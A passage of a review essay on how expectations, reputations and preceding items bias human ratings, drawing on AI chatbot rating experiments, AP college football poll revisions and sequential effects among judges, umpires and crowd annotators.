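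Two other measures predicted the change in impressions much better. One was whether the model had met the participant's expectations, which had correlations of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. This link is nearly true by definition, since a person who expects little and gets a lot will both report that the model exceeded their expectations and raise their rating. Morabito and colleagues reply that they took the two measures at different times and on different scales, but both still compare the same experience with the same expectations.

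The other was how much more capable participants felt of doing the tasks with the model, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.36. This is more informative because it concerns the user's own abilities. People may judge a model partly by how it makes them feel, or they may have noticed when a model was helpful in ways the judge's scores didn't capture.

### Reputations the experiment did not touch

Each false name came from the same family as the real model, so nobody used a Claude model under a GPT name or the reverse. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a model's rank within its maker's range, but not the effect of the maker's reputation. It would not detect a participant's distrust of OpenAI if that distrust applied equally to all three of its models.

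Morabito and colleagues also didn't ask what people already thought of the models named on the landing page. They asked only about general experience with chatbots, which made no detectable difference to the results. Someone who had used the named model daily for months probably read the description differently from someone who had never heard of it. Without that information, the experiment measures how people respond to a new claim they had no reason to doubt, and may be a poor guide to opinions people have formed themselves.

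Participants also did everything in one sitting, with a model that didn't change, so the results can't show whether ratings lag when a company improves its model or whether the effect of a description fades after a week of use. They rated a single named model, which is very different from making blind comparisons in an arena.

### One model behind two star ratings

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, avoided the problem of different models by using only one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They offered 365 people in the United Kingdom a choice between two chatbots, both of which were this model under the invented name GREGALE. One had a performance rating of five stars out of five and the other had three.

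The study mainly tested whether energy labels would persuade people to choose a more efficient model. About half of the participants saw only the stars. The rest also saw grades like those on European household appliances, with an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one. The grades raised the share of people who chose the three-star chatbot from 4.7% to 39.3%.

For the ratings, Klesel and Messer looked only at the 173 people who had seen the energy grades.

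| | Five stars (105 people) | Three stars (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Median perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Median number of prompts | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Both differences in the ratings were statistically significant. The test results imply that a random user of the five-star chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the other about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for perceived quality is also about 63%. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so its ability can't explain these differences.

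The differences between the two groups could come from the participants, though, because they chose their own description. Someone who gives up two stars to save energy may be less enthusiastic about AI, and so less satisfied with any chatbot, or may care less about the task. Klesel and Messer found that the energy grades had more influence on people with strong environmental attitudes, so the two groups almost certainly differed in at least one respect before they used the chatbot.

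The analysis included only the people who saw the energy grades, to reduce this problem. Hardly anyone in the other group had picked three stars, so combining the groups would have made the problem worse. But the restriction doesn't solve it, because the remaining people had still chosen for themselves.

Klesel and Messer randomly assigned only the energy grades. One could therefore compare the average satisfaction of everyone who saw the grades with that of everyone who didn't. If the three-star description lowers satisfaction, the first group should be slightly less satisfied, because more of its members chose that description. But the grades changed the choice of only about 35% of people. An effect of half a standard deviation on each of them would lower the group's average by only 0.17 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably with 365 participants. The grades might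 also affect satisfaction directly, for instance by making people feel guilty about using an F-rated chatbot.

The result is consistent with a poor rating making the same answers seem worse, but it can't establish that effect. Assigning the star ratings at random would have settled the question. The experiment also doesn't test company reputation, since Klesel and Messer invented the brand to keep opinions about real companies from affecting the results. The stars are more like a position on a leaderboard, and Klesel and Messer took the idea for the display from one.

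### Earlier experiments with AI that did not exist

This line of research borrows from medicine, where a patient can feel better after taking a sugar pill because they believe it is a drug. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) used a nonexistent AI system as the placebo. They asked 369 people to solve word puzzles. They told a third of them that an AI was watching them through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them, another third that it was adjusting the difficulty according to their mistakes, and the rest that they would get no help. Nobody actually got help, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone.

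People who believed in the AI expected to do better, and after finishing the puzzles they still thought they had, but their error rate was not significantly different. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the imaginary webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought the system was helping, but again their errors did not change significantly.

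This evidence is in one respect cleaner than that from the later chatbot studies. There was no AI, so any benefit participants attributed to it must have come from the description or from chance. But participants rated their own performance, not answers written by a model, and such answers are usually easier to check than whether a hidden system has made a puzzle more suitable.

In a follow-up study, *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"*, Kloft, Welsch, Kosch and Villa (2024) told some participants that an AI would make them worse at a task of telling letters apart. There was again no AI, and people expected to do well with it even after this warning. This seems to conflict with the low starting ratings of the undersold group in the chatbot experiment. Perhaps people doubt that a researcher would give them a harmful AI but readily believe that one model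 is weaker than another from the same company.

A good reputation can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Michalco and others, in which people read positive, neutral or negative reviews of a video game before playing it. Positive reviews led to higher ratings when the game lived up to them. When it didn't, people reacted against the reviews, and the disappointment had a stronger effect than the praise. This would mean that an admired company's name raises the ratings of a new AI model's good answers and lowers those of its bad ones.

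### Expectations and company names

*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on expectations, two studies with a total sample of 1,260. Raters read short statements that raised or lowered their expectations, then rated a set of suggestions. Higher expectations led to higher ratings for suggestions of equal quality, and the distortion grew as the gap between expectations and real performance widened. The pattern appeared both in people and in language models acting as judges.

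The direction matches what the reputation argument predicts, and participants judged the suggestions themselves, whereas those in the chatbot experiment rated a whole session with a model. However, the suggestions were equivalent but not quite identical. A statement written to change expectations is also likely to be more pointed than a company's name, which most people have seen many times and may have stopped noticing.

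The obvious experiment would show each person the same answer under the name of a randomly chosen AI company. No one appears to have published such an experiment with human raters, which is surprising because most of the debate about leaderboards concerns this effect. The experiment would be cheap, since it needs only saved answers and a few hundred paid raters. There is not yet a good estimate of how much the name OpenAI, Google or Anthropic raises or lowers a rating.

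### "AI" and "human" labels

Researchers have done far more work on what happens when people learn that a text comes from an AI. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to popular questions, some by humans and some by language models, and told half of the participants which were which. According to HSE University, the questions came from sites such as Stack Overflow, and the models included ChatGPT and Claude. People generally preferred the models' answers, but much less so when they knew the source.

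Raj, Berg and Seamans found a similar penalty for creative writing. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, telling readers that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2% across all the experiments.

The size of this penalty is a poor guide to how much a model's reputation affects its ratings. A penalty on all AI models needn't change their order, and the reasons behind it may be different. A model's reputation is an expectation about the quality of its answers, whereas a reader who wants a poem to come from someone's life may mark down AI poetry without expecting it to be badly written. PsyPost reports that Raj and his colleagues tried to remove the penalty in five further experiments, some of which had people first read articles about the impressive abilities of machines, but nothing worked reliably. If the penalty came mainly from low expectations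 of quality, those articles should have reduced it.

The penalty for an AI label isn't always large. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and humans wrote the other half, and the label was independent of the real author. In their first experiment, advice from GPT-4 scored 4.13 out of 5 under a "human" label and 3.91 under an "AI" label. For advice from humans, the scores were 3.64 and 3.52. The effect of the label did not reach the strict significance threshold they had set in advance.

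Nearly a third of the original participants couldn't remember afterwards what they had read about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded them, so the small effect comes from people who did remember, but the researchers still suspected that the label had been too easy to overlook. In a second experiment with 500 people, they repeated the label on every screen and added an icon of a person or a robot. The label now made a significant difference to the quality ratings, which averaged 3.91 for advice labelled "human" and 3.60 for advice labelled "AI". The real author made about twice as much difference, and people again preferred the advice from GPT-4, by 4.05 to 3.46.

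The two experiments differed in other ways, and the second had no group without a label, so the icon may not explain the larger effect. But if visibility does matter, mentioning a model's name once before a rating session could influence raters less than keeping it on the screen the whole time, as a chat product does.

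## What football polls show about how experts revise a ranking

These experiments each lasted a single sitting, but US college football polls record how people revise their opinions over months. About sixty journalists rank the same teams every week of the season, and economists have compared their revisions with those implied by Bayes' rule.

### How the poll works

More than a hundred universities have a team in the top division, and each team plays fewer than fifteen games a season, usually one a week. Most of the teams never play each other, so results alone aren't enough to rank them. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has run a poll to rank them since 1936. According to Newsday (2025), the voters are writers and broadcasters who cover the sport, and each submits a ranked list of 25 teams. First place is worth 25 points, second place 24, and so on down to 1. AP ranks the teams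 by their total points.

Voters cast the first ballot in August, before anyone has played. They have to rely on last season's results, which players and coaches have stayed, and their general opinion of a university's football. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AP Top 25 ballot review* (2026), one voter explains that he ranked Ole Miss, the University of Mississippi, 15th when the group had it ninth because he had doubts about the head coach, who had taken over a team that was already winning.

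Once the season starts, most games are played on Saturday, and voters send in a revised list by late Sunday morning. AP publishes the new group ranking that afternoon, so voters can see what the others think before they next revise their own lists.

AP tells voters to judge teams on performance, not reputation, and invites them to make large changes to their rankings. The rules reproduced in College Poll Archive's *AP Voting Guidelines* allow a voter to move the 16th team above the eighth if the 16th has just won an important game and the eighth has lost badly to a mediocre opponent. AP added the sentence about reputation only in 2008, and its poll organiser told Stone and Zafar that it was meant to encourage voters to respond to results.

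Voters don't rank teams on results alone. Clemson lost its first game of 2008 by 24 points, and in the next poll it still got more poll points than over 90 other teams, most of which had won or had lost by less. Voters evidently thought that Clemson was a good team that had played badly. They could have been using its track record sensibly or anchoring on it, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

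The poll is unusually good for telling the two apart, because a researcher knows what evidence the voters have seen. Each team has at most one important result a week, and decades of scores show how often a strong team loses to a weak one. The voters are experts, and their ballots are public. They aren't rewarded for accuracy, but they seem to take the job seriously. *Lessons from a year voting in the AP Top 25 poll* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) describes a voter staying up into the early hours every week to catch all the results. In 2006, AP dropped a voter who had mistaken a win for a loss.

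### Estimating the correct revision

In *Testing Bayesian Updating with the AP Top 25*, Stone (2008) studied the ballots of 64 voters from the first seven weeks of the 2006 season. No official true ranking exists, so he used each voter's final ballot in January as the true ranking for that voter. This treats a September ballot as a forecast of how the same voter will rank the teams after all the games are over.

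For the prior, he counted where teams at each August rank ended up. Of the teams that voters put first, 53% finished in their top six and none dropped off their lists. Of those they put tenth, 23% finished in the top six and 38% dropped off. For the evidence, he used scores since 1989 to count how often teams that finished in one part of the ranking beat teams from another part, and by how much, at home and away. Bayes' rule combines the two into new probabilities for each team after each game. Sorting the teams by their expected final place gives a benchmark ballot to compare with the real one.

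A simplified case shows why the same loss should affect two teams differently. Suppose a team is either excellent or merely good, and that excellent teams lose a certain kind of game 20% of the time and good teams 50%. A voter is 80% sure that team A is excellent. If A loses, the probability falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

If the voter is only 50% sure that team B is excellent, the same loss lowers that probability to about 29%. The voter should still think that A is probably excellent but that B probably isn't.

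How many places a team should drop after a loss also depends on how much better it is than the teams below it. In 2006, teams in a voter's preseason top ten had an expected final place of 11.5, compared with 25.6 for teams the voter ranked 11 to 25 and 28.9 for teams the voter left out but at least one other voter listed. Top-ten teams therefore had a large lead over the rest. The 18th team was hardly better than many unlisted teams, so one loss should have dropped it below a lot of them.

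### Too far down for the best teams

The table gives the average number of places a team moved after a game, with the benchmark next to it. Positive numbers mean the team moved up.

| Place before the game | After a win | Benchmark | After a loss | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −6.6 | −2.8 |
| 6–10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −6.8 | −3.9 |
| 11–15 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −6.6 | −8.0 |
| 16–20 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
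| 21–25 | 2.4 | 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| All | 1.2 | 1.3 | −4.8 | −4.3 |

The bottom row makes the voters look almost perfect. But they dropped top-ten teams by 6.7 places after a loss when 3.4 would have been right, and they dropped teams in places 11 to 20 too little. When a team near the bottom of the list won, they moved it up only about half as far as they should have. (The falls in the last group are small because Stone treated any team that left the list as if it were just below the last team that stayed.)

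Voters gave up too easily on the most admired teams, which should have been the hardest to dislodge if voters simply anchored on reputation. Kirk Bohls, who had voted in the poll for 46 years, said his ballot after a weekend of upsets in October 2024 was his most difficult by far. According to Olson (2024), in *How AP Top 25 voters ranked the latest poll with Alabama's loss*, he struggled to decide how much to penalise the losers.

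Stone thinks the pattern depends on how striking the news is. Everyone notices when one of the best teams in the country loses. Home advantage is easy to forget, and voters gave home wins about 1.7 places too much credit relative to away wins. They also paid too little attention to the margin when a team beat an unranked opponent, so the winner rose about one place less than it should have for every extra 20 points. Very large wins are informative, since the eventual top six beat long-unranked visitors by 49 points or more nearly three times as often as the best unranked teams did. Against ranked opponents, where the score gets more attention, voters gave the margin about the right weight.

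People can also easily overlook how strong their own opinions are. Voters presumably know that they think the third team is better than the 18th, but they may not notice how much surer they should be about the third. To check this, Stone assumed that voters were following Bayes' rule and searched 15,625 sets of prior beliefs for the ones that would best explain their ballots. The best fit had voters losing confidence in the top six teams in weeks three, six and seven, the only weeks in which a team from the group's top six lost. Voters had behaved as if they were sure of these teams whenever the teams won and had never been sure of them when they lost, a pattern that no consistent opinion would produce.

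This explanation is plausible, but he judged how striking voters found each result from the kind of information involved and didn't measure it. That leaves some room to fit the explanation to the findings. An experiment that varied the prominence of the same result would be a better test.

One of his estimates comes close to measuring the effect of an established reputation. After a win, teams that no voter had ranked in the previous two seasons rose about 1.5 places less, relative to the benchmark, than teams with a recent record. Distrust of unfamiliar teams could explain this difference. But the estimate has a standard error of 1.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The error is that large partly because only about 200 of the 8,028 revisions after wins involved such a team. Voters may also be justified in being more cautious about a team with no recent record.

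### How far to trust the benchmark

The voters' old ballots were on average 3.73 places per team away from their final ballots. Their revised ballots were 3.61 places away, and the benchmark ballots were 3.39 places away, so the voters achieved about a third of the benchmark's improvement. The benchmark was closer than the revised ballot for 58 of the 64 voters, and significantly closer for 24.

This comparison favors the benchmark, because Stone estimated the priors from how teams finished in 2006, which no voter knew in September. He defends this by arguing that 2006 looked much like earlier years. He also ran a fairer test on the published group rankings of 2004 to 2006, using only earlier seasons for the priors. The benchmark lost its lead in that test, at 6.33 places from the final ranking compared with 6.30 for the voters' actual ranking. The group still dropped top-ten teams about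 three places too far after a loss and teams in places 11 to 25 about two places too little. The errors therefore seem to be real, but what voters learn from watching games and following injuries apparently improves their rankings about as much as the errors worsen them.

Using the final ballot as the truth is a bigger problem for studying reputation anchoring, because it hides any bias that lasts all season. If a voter starts a famous team at fifth and still has it eighth in January because of its name, when its results deserve 15th, eighth counts as correct and the slow decline doesn't count as an error. The method can still detect voters who are slow to reach their own final opinion. Using the group's final ranking instead gave similar results, but the whole group could share the bias.

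The same problem might create some of the apparent overreaction. If a voter drops a famous team to 12th after a loss, then gradually moves it back to sixth because of its reputation, the drop will look excessive, although it may have been the voter's most accurate judgment of the year. The study doesn't show that this happened, but the final ballots can't rule it out.

### Too little attention to other voters

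The clearest evidence of slow revision comes from how voters use one another's opinions. Stone and Zafar extended the analysis to the 2006 to 2008 seasons, with more than 30,000 observations, and added the published group ranking to the evidence. Adding it made the benchmark more accurate, so individual voters could have learned something from that ranking.

Suppose a voter ranks a team 20th, the group ranks it 15th, and the team wins. The voter should move it up about three places more than they would if they and the group had agreed on its rank, but voters moved it up only about 1.5 places more. They also underreacted when the group ranked a winning team lower than they did. After losses they came closer to the benchmark, which Stone and Zafar attribute to losses being clearer evidence. A voter can explain away an unconvincing win more easily than a defeat.

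Stone and Zafar call this behaviour stubbornness. In a later version, *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab?* (2014), they write only that voters appear to undervalue the rankings of their peers. The problem with the final ballots has the opposite effect here, so the true underreaction is, if anything, larger. A voter who ignores the group all season will also ignore it in January, and the method will count that as correct.

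These voters hold on to their own earlier ballots, which isn't quite the same as holding on to a team's reputation. The group ranking is probably a better measure of reputation, and voters follow it less than they should. They may also stick to their earlier ballots for reasons unrelated to belief, such as not wanting to look indecisive in public. But Stone and Zafar suspect that voters' concern for their own standing mostly pushes them towards the group. Newer members of the panel followed the group more closely, and so did voters in 2007 and 2008, when websites had begun to criticize individual ballots.

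If voters gave the group more attention, each ballot would be more accurate, but the ballots would also be more alike. The poll would then lose some of the independent opinions that make its average useful.

### Teams that barely beat expectations

Andrews, Logan and Sinkey (2012), in *Identifying Confirmatory Bias in the Field*, object to using a simulated Bayesian voter as a benchmark. They argue that nobody can reconstruct everything a journalist knows about a team, so a gap between the ballot and the benchmark may reflect a fault in the benchmark. They therefore looked for a situation in which the correct revision was obvious without a simulation.

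The betting market offers a way to test how poll voters revise their rankings. Before each game, bookmakers publish a predicted margin, and these predictions are right on average. A team predicted to win by seven points beats the prediction if it wins by eight and misses it if it wins by six. A team can't control its score that precisely, so the two-point difference is almost no evidence of its quality. A Bayesian voter should treat the two teams almost identically.

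Andrews and colleagues collected the results of 31 prominent teams from 1985 to 2008 and picked out 417 games that ended within three and a half points of the prediction. Teams that narrowly beat the prediction gained 29.7 more poll points than teams that narrowly missed it. One poll point is one place on one voter's ballot, so the difference is equivalent to nearly half of the sixty or so voters moving the team up a place. It is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the change in poll points in these games. The margin of error is wide, from about 7 to 52 poll points. The effect didn't fade as the season went on, so voters apparently didn't learn to ignore such small differences.

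They interpret the jump as confirmation bias, which they define as overreacting to weak evidence that supports an existing opinion. Voters already think well of any team on their list, and trivial good news makes them think better of it. Overreaction, like underreaction, could therefore help preserve a good reputation.

The true effect is probably smaller than 29.7 points. When bookmakers expect a close game, a team that beats the prediction has often also won, and a win is real evidence of quality. Of the teams just above the prediction, 88.3% won, compared with 84.3% of those just below it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could still matter because a loss lowers a team's ranking so much. In Stone's data, a win and a loss differ by about six places per ballot, or some 350 points across the panel, so a gap of 4 percentage points in the win rate would account for 14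 points, almost half of the jump. When Andrews and colleagues adjusted for winning and for earlier performance, using slightly narrower and wider ranges of games, they got estimates of 15 to 21 points. They consider the adjustment unnecessary because the two groups of teams were so similar, but the smaller estimates look more believable.

The jump also may not be related to prior opinions. The analysis included only teams that voters liked, so there is no comparison with teams they held in low regard. A voter with no prior opinion who sorted results into "better than expected" and "worse than expected" would produce the same jump.

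That simpler habit would fit several of the other findings. Voters seem to respond strongly to whether a team won or lost, and less to the margin. Logan (2007), in *Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom*, examined 25 years of polls for 25 leading teams and found that winning by a large margin brought almost no benefit, and that beating a strong opponent was worth no more than beating a weak one. A rater of AI models with the same habit would notice whether a model passed a task and pay little attention to how hard the task was.

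### Bias that comes from self-interest

A rater can also favour a name for reasons unrelated to what they believe. Football coaches have their own poll, which until 2013 helped decide which teams played in the most lucrative end-of-season games. Kotchen and Potoski (2011), in *Conflicts of Interest Distort Public Evaluations*, compared 363 coaches' ballots with computer rankings. Coaches put their own team more than two places too high and other teams from their own league nearly one place too high. They also favoured teams whose selection would earn their university money, by about one place for every $3.3 million to $5 million.

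Better evidence wouldn't correct this kind of bias, because the coach may already know that the team isn't that good. AP voters have much less reason to overrate a team. The guidelines forbid professional ties to the universities they cover, and Stone found only weak signs that they favoured teams from their own state. Someone rating an AI model who works for its developer, or who has just persuaded their employer to buy a licence, is in a position more like the coach's, so a high rating from them is poor evidence of anchoring.

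### How much the August ballot is worth

Voters have good reason to revise their rankings slowly if their first opinions were accurate, as they are at the top of the list. PFF's *How often do preseason top-5 teams perform like it?* reports that over twelve seasons, 55% of the sixty teams that started in the top five also finished there, compared with the less than 5% expected from picking teams at random. Only five of the sixty dropped out of the ranking altogether.

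The August ballot is a much weaker guide to the lower ranks. On3's *Preseason AP Top 25 Poll historical trends show massive shakeups to come* reports that since 2014 an average of 11 of the 25 preseason teams have finished the season unranked. The ballot doesn't reliably predict the exact order either. ABC News' *Georgia No. 1 in preseason AP Top 25* reports that by 2024 only 11 teams had started and finished a season in first place since the preseason poll began in 1950.

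These figures partly measure the voters' consistency, because the same people produce the first ranking and the last. If a high ranking in August raises a team's ranking in January, anchoring will make the August ballot look accurate. Championships are a better check, since the final game is decided on the field. On3 notes that in the 21 seasons up to 2024, all but two champions had started in the top seven. This check isn't fully independent of human judgment, because people choose which teams compete for the title, but it is hard to explain such a record by anchoring alone.

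A voter should therefore be slow to give up on a top-five team and quick to revise the lower half of the list, but the 2006 ballots show nearly the opposite.

Revising a ranking slowly also makes more sense later in the season, since one result counts for less after ten games than after two. Logan found that a late loss lowers a team's ranking less than an early one, contrary to what most fans believe. A Bayesian voter would behave this way, but so would a voter who had made up their mind in October and stopped paying attention.

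### What applies to people who rate AI models

AP voters see the teams' names, get a clear result every week and revise a list they wrote themselves. Most people who rate AI models do none of these things. A visitor to an anonymous arena picks one of two answers without seeing the models' names and never returns to that judgment, so the football evidence doesn't bear on whether reputation biases that choice. The evidence is more relevant to a reviewer or a company's purchasing team that keeps a ranked list of named models and updates it as new ones come out.

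Even for them, the evidence is usually less clear than a football score. A wrong answer can go unnoticed for weeks, and two people can disagree about whether an answer was good. The football journalists who vote in the polls came closest to the Bayesian revision after losses, the least ambiguous results they see. People who rate AI models may therefore well be slower than these voters to give up an opinion, though the polls don't measure how much slower.

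The polls are also a poor test of what happens when quality changes. Stone found no clear sign that the teams that finished high had improved during the season, so his voters were gradually learning about teams whose quality stayed roughly the same. The closest equivalent in football to the release of a new model is the break between seasons, when players and coaches leave. Washington finished second in the season that ended in January 2024, then lost its head coach, its quarterback and many other players. The voters left it off their next preseason ranking, the first time since 1951 that this had happened to a team that finished second. This suggests that experts can drop a reputation at once, at least when everyone knows that a team has changed.

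The same people can revise too little or too much depending on the news, and this probably carries over from football voters to AI raters. An admired model that makes one embarrassing, widely reported mistake may lose more of its reputation than it should, while a little-known company's steady improvement goes almost unnoticed. Nobody has tested this on AI raters, and a study that reported only an average could easily miss it. The football voters' revisions looked nearly Bayesian on average, even though they dropped the best teams twice as far as they should have.

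## How earlier outputs affect later ratings

A rater can form an opinion of a model during the rating session, even if the models have no names. A visitor to Arena who asks three questions before voting reads three answers from the model on the left and three from the one on the right. If the left-hand model gets the first question wrong, the visitor may read its next two answers with suspicion.

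Some suspicion is reasonable, because one mistake is evidence that claims the visitor can't check may also be wrong. The suspicion becomes an error when it lowers the score of an answer that is plainly good. Suppose a model's three answers deserve 40, 70 and 70 out of 100, an average of 60, and the visitor moves each later score a fifth of the way towards the first. The two good answers get 64 each, and the average falls to 56. If the weak answer comes last instead, it gets 46, and the average is 62.

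Reputation anchoring can only happen if the rater can tell which outputs come from the same system. Showing each system's outputs in a fixed place on the screen is enough, and a recognisable style may be too. A simpler effect doesn't depend on this, because any output might change the rating of the next one, even if a different system produced it. Most of the evidence is about this simpler effect, and much of it comes from studies of people who judge athletes, asylum cases and exam papers.

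### Gymnasts, asylum seekers and baseball pitches

*Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) reports assimilation in gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics, meaning that gymnasts got higher scores when the gymnast before them had done well. But *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) describes an analysis of the 2009 world championships that found no such effect among similarly elite judges.

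Other professionals err in the opposite direction. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied professionals whose cases arrive in random or nearly random order, or whose decisions the researchers could check for correctness. US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had just accepted one. Even among pitches that crossed the plate in the same place, baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the call is hardest.

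The third group were loan officers in India, who reviewed real applications in an experiment. The experimenters shuffled the applications and knew which loans were good. Among officers who approved a moderate share of applications and whose pay didn't depend on accuracy, the order reversed up to 9% of decisions. Stronger incentives, experience and more time spent on an application all reduced the effect.

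The asylum figure is at the top of a range of estimates. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's 2014 draft reports an effect of only 0.5 points across all 150,357 decisions, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The effect reaches 3.3 points when judges who don't accept or reject nearly everyone decide two cases of the same legal type on the same day. It is close to zero when the two cases fall on different days.

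These reversals may come from a contrast effect or from the gambler's fallacy, which is the expectation that short runs will balance out. Under the gambler's fallacy, a judge who has just accepted someone expects the next case to be weaker before opening the file. With a contrast effect, the judge reads the file and finds it weak compared with the previous one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue lean towards the gambler's fallacy because the strength of the previous asylum or loan case didn't affect the next decision once they controlled for whether that case was approved. They can't rule out contrast, since they may have measured case strength badly.

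A voter who has picked the left-hand answer three times may feel that the right-hand one is due a win, but if the site assigns sides at random, this adds noise without favouring any model. But when someone rates a single named assistant with thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the gambler's fallacy would make another thumbs-up less likely after several in a row, which works against a good reputation.

### The usual test and its two traps

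Researchers usually test for these effects with a regression that predicts each rating from the quality of the item and the rating the same person gave just before:

rating(t) = β0 + β1 × rating(t − 1) + β2 × quality(t) + error

The quality measure must come from another source, such as an expert's label. If raters respond only to the item in front of them and the items come in random order, β1 should be zero. A positive β1 suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

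Differences between raters can make β1 positive even when order influences nobody. Suppose two raters score equally good items. One averages 80 and the other 60, and each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10. In the pooled data, high scores tend to follow high scores because the lenient rater gave both. Half of the variance comes from the difference between the raters, so β1 is about 0.5.

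The natural remedy is to subtract each rater's average, or to give each rater a separate constant in the regression, which does the same thing. This creates a false negative link. If a rater gives only two scores, say 70 and 80, subtracting the average leaves −5 and +5, and one will always be positive when the other is negative. With n scores, the deviations from the average must add up to zero. The expected correlation between any two of them is then

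−1 / (n − 1)

That is −0.25 for a session of five ratings, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred. Sessions in which people rate AI outputs can be short, so an analyst who subtracts each rater's average could easily report a contrast effect that doesn't exist.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue avoid this by controlling for an average that leaves out the current decision, or for a moving average of the decisions just before it. Neither control is perfect, and a moving average of only a few decisions measures leniency imprecisely, so some of the spurious positive link can remain. When they instead gave each decision-maker a separate constant, their estimates became more negative, as the formula predicts.

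Kramer's study of diving shows how much these choices can matter. He collected 3,872 scores from the eight synchronised diving finals of the 2012 and 2016 Olympics and correlated each score with the one the same judge gave the previous dive. When he analysed each event as a whole, the correlation was positive in all eight, ranging from 0.04 to 0.29. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower scores for them, so high scores cluster early and low scores late. This raises the correlation, just as mixing lenient and strict raters does. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the correlations were negative in six events, between −0.19 and −0.36, and zero in the other two. He concluded that the judges showed contrast.

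That conclusion may be due in large part to the second trap. A round has only eight dives, and a correlation within the round removes the round's average. The formula gives a correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, even for unbiased judges. The average over the eight events is −0.21, so roughly two thirds of the apparent contrast could be an artefact. The analysis also has no independent measure of how well each pair dived. The organisers draw the order once and keep it for every round, so if strong and weak pairs happen to alternate, the same negative pattern appears in every round.

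### Crowd workers who label text

Labeling text for pay is closer to rating AI outputs. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, ran the regression on several existing datasets of such labels and found both effects.

In two of them, workers chose between two labels to judge either whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events came first. Workers were less likely to choose a label if they had just used it. Among workers who agreed with experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second, on the log-odds scale. If a worker would give an item a certain label half the time after using the other label, then after using that same label, the worker would give it about 46% of the time in the first task and 36% in the second.

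In another dataset, workers rated how well machine translations of Spanish news kept the original meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. Here the link was positive. It was small for good workers (0.030) and much larger for workers whose scores had failed the quality checks (0.192). For good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on what the scale meant.

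The figure of 0.030 is probably too low. The dataset had no expert scores, so Mathur and colleagues used the average score from at least fifteen workers as the measure of quality. All the workers on a batch had seen the sentences in the same order, so any bias they shared is part of that average, and the regression can't detect it.

Mathur and colleagues also found that translations that followed a low-scoring one got scores 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging fifteen workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, which they attribute to the workers seeing the translations in the same order. This estimate may be too high, because it doesn't adjust for the current translation's quality, and good translations may have followed good ones by chance. If scores are roughly normal, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart,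 so a β1 of 0.030 would produce a gap of only 0.07. The real effect may lie between the two estimates.

Even the larger figure wouldn't necessarily change which translation system scores highest. The systems appeared in random order, so over many sentences each followed good and bad translations about equally often. The scores of individual sentences remain biased, which is a bigger problem for anyone who uses them as training data. The random order also gave workers little chance to form an opinion of any one system, so this is evidence about the effect of neighbouring items, not the effect of reputation.

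### What seems to decide the direction

A popular explanation is that the direction of the effect depends on whether the judge is looking for similarities or differences. If two performances seem alike, the judge notices what they share and moves the second score towards the first, but if they seem different, the judge notices the differences and moves it away. After finding assimilation at the Olympics, Damisch and colleagues were able to produce either effect in experiments. In some they made two gymnasts appear to come from the same country or from different ones, and in others they used an unrelated task to put people in the habit of looking for similarities or differences.

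Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, got similar results from people grading exams. The first student did well or badly, and a separate task had the graders focus on similarities or differences. Assimilation was more likely when they focused on similarities, and contrast when they focused on differences. Assimilation was stronger across the three experiments.

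The explanation is better supported in experiments, where researchers control what people look for, than as a way to predict what judges will do elsewhere. Kramer expected assimilation in synchronised diving because the divers look alike and try to move alike. When he found the opposite, he suggested that judging synchronisation makes people look for differences. The theory could have explained either result after the fact, so this one adds little support for it.

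The form of the answer may also matter. In the data from Mathur and colleagues, choices between two labels showed reversals and ratings on a long scale showed assimilation. The asylum judges, loan officers and umpires, who also had two options, fit this pattern. People may notice a run of identical yes-or-no answers and feel that it has gone on too long, but not see scores such as 71, 68 and 74 as a run. Essay graders fit the pattern less well. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes early experiments in which college students scored mediocre essays higher after poor essays than after good ones, which is contrast on a scale. Those experiments mostly used untrained raters who made few ratings. Results from large examinations differed, and the study itself reports assimilation.

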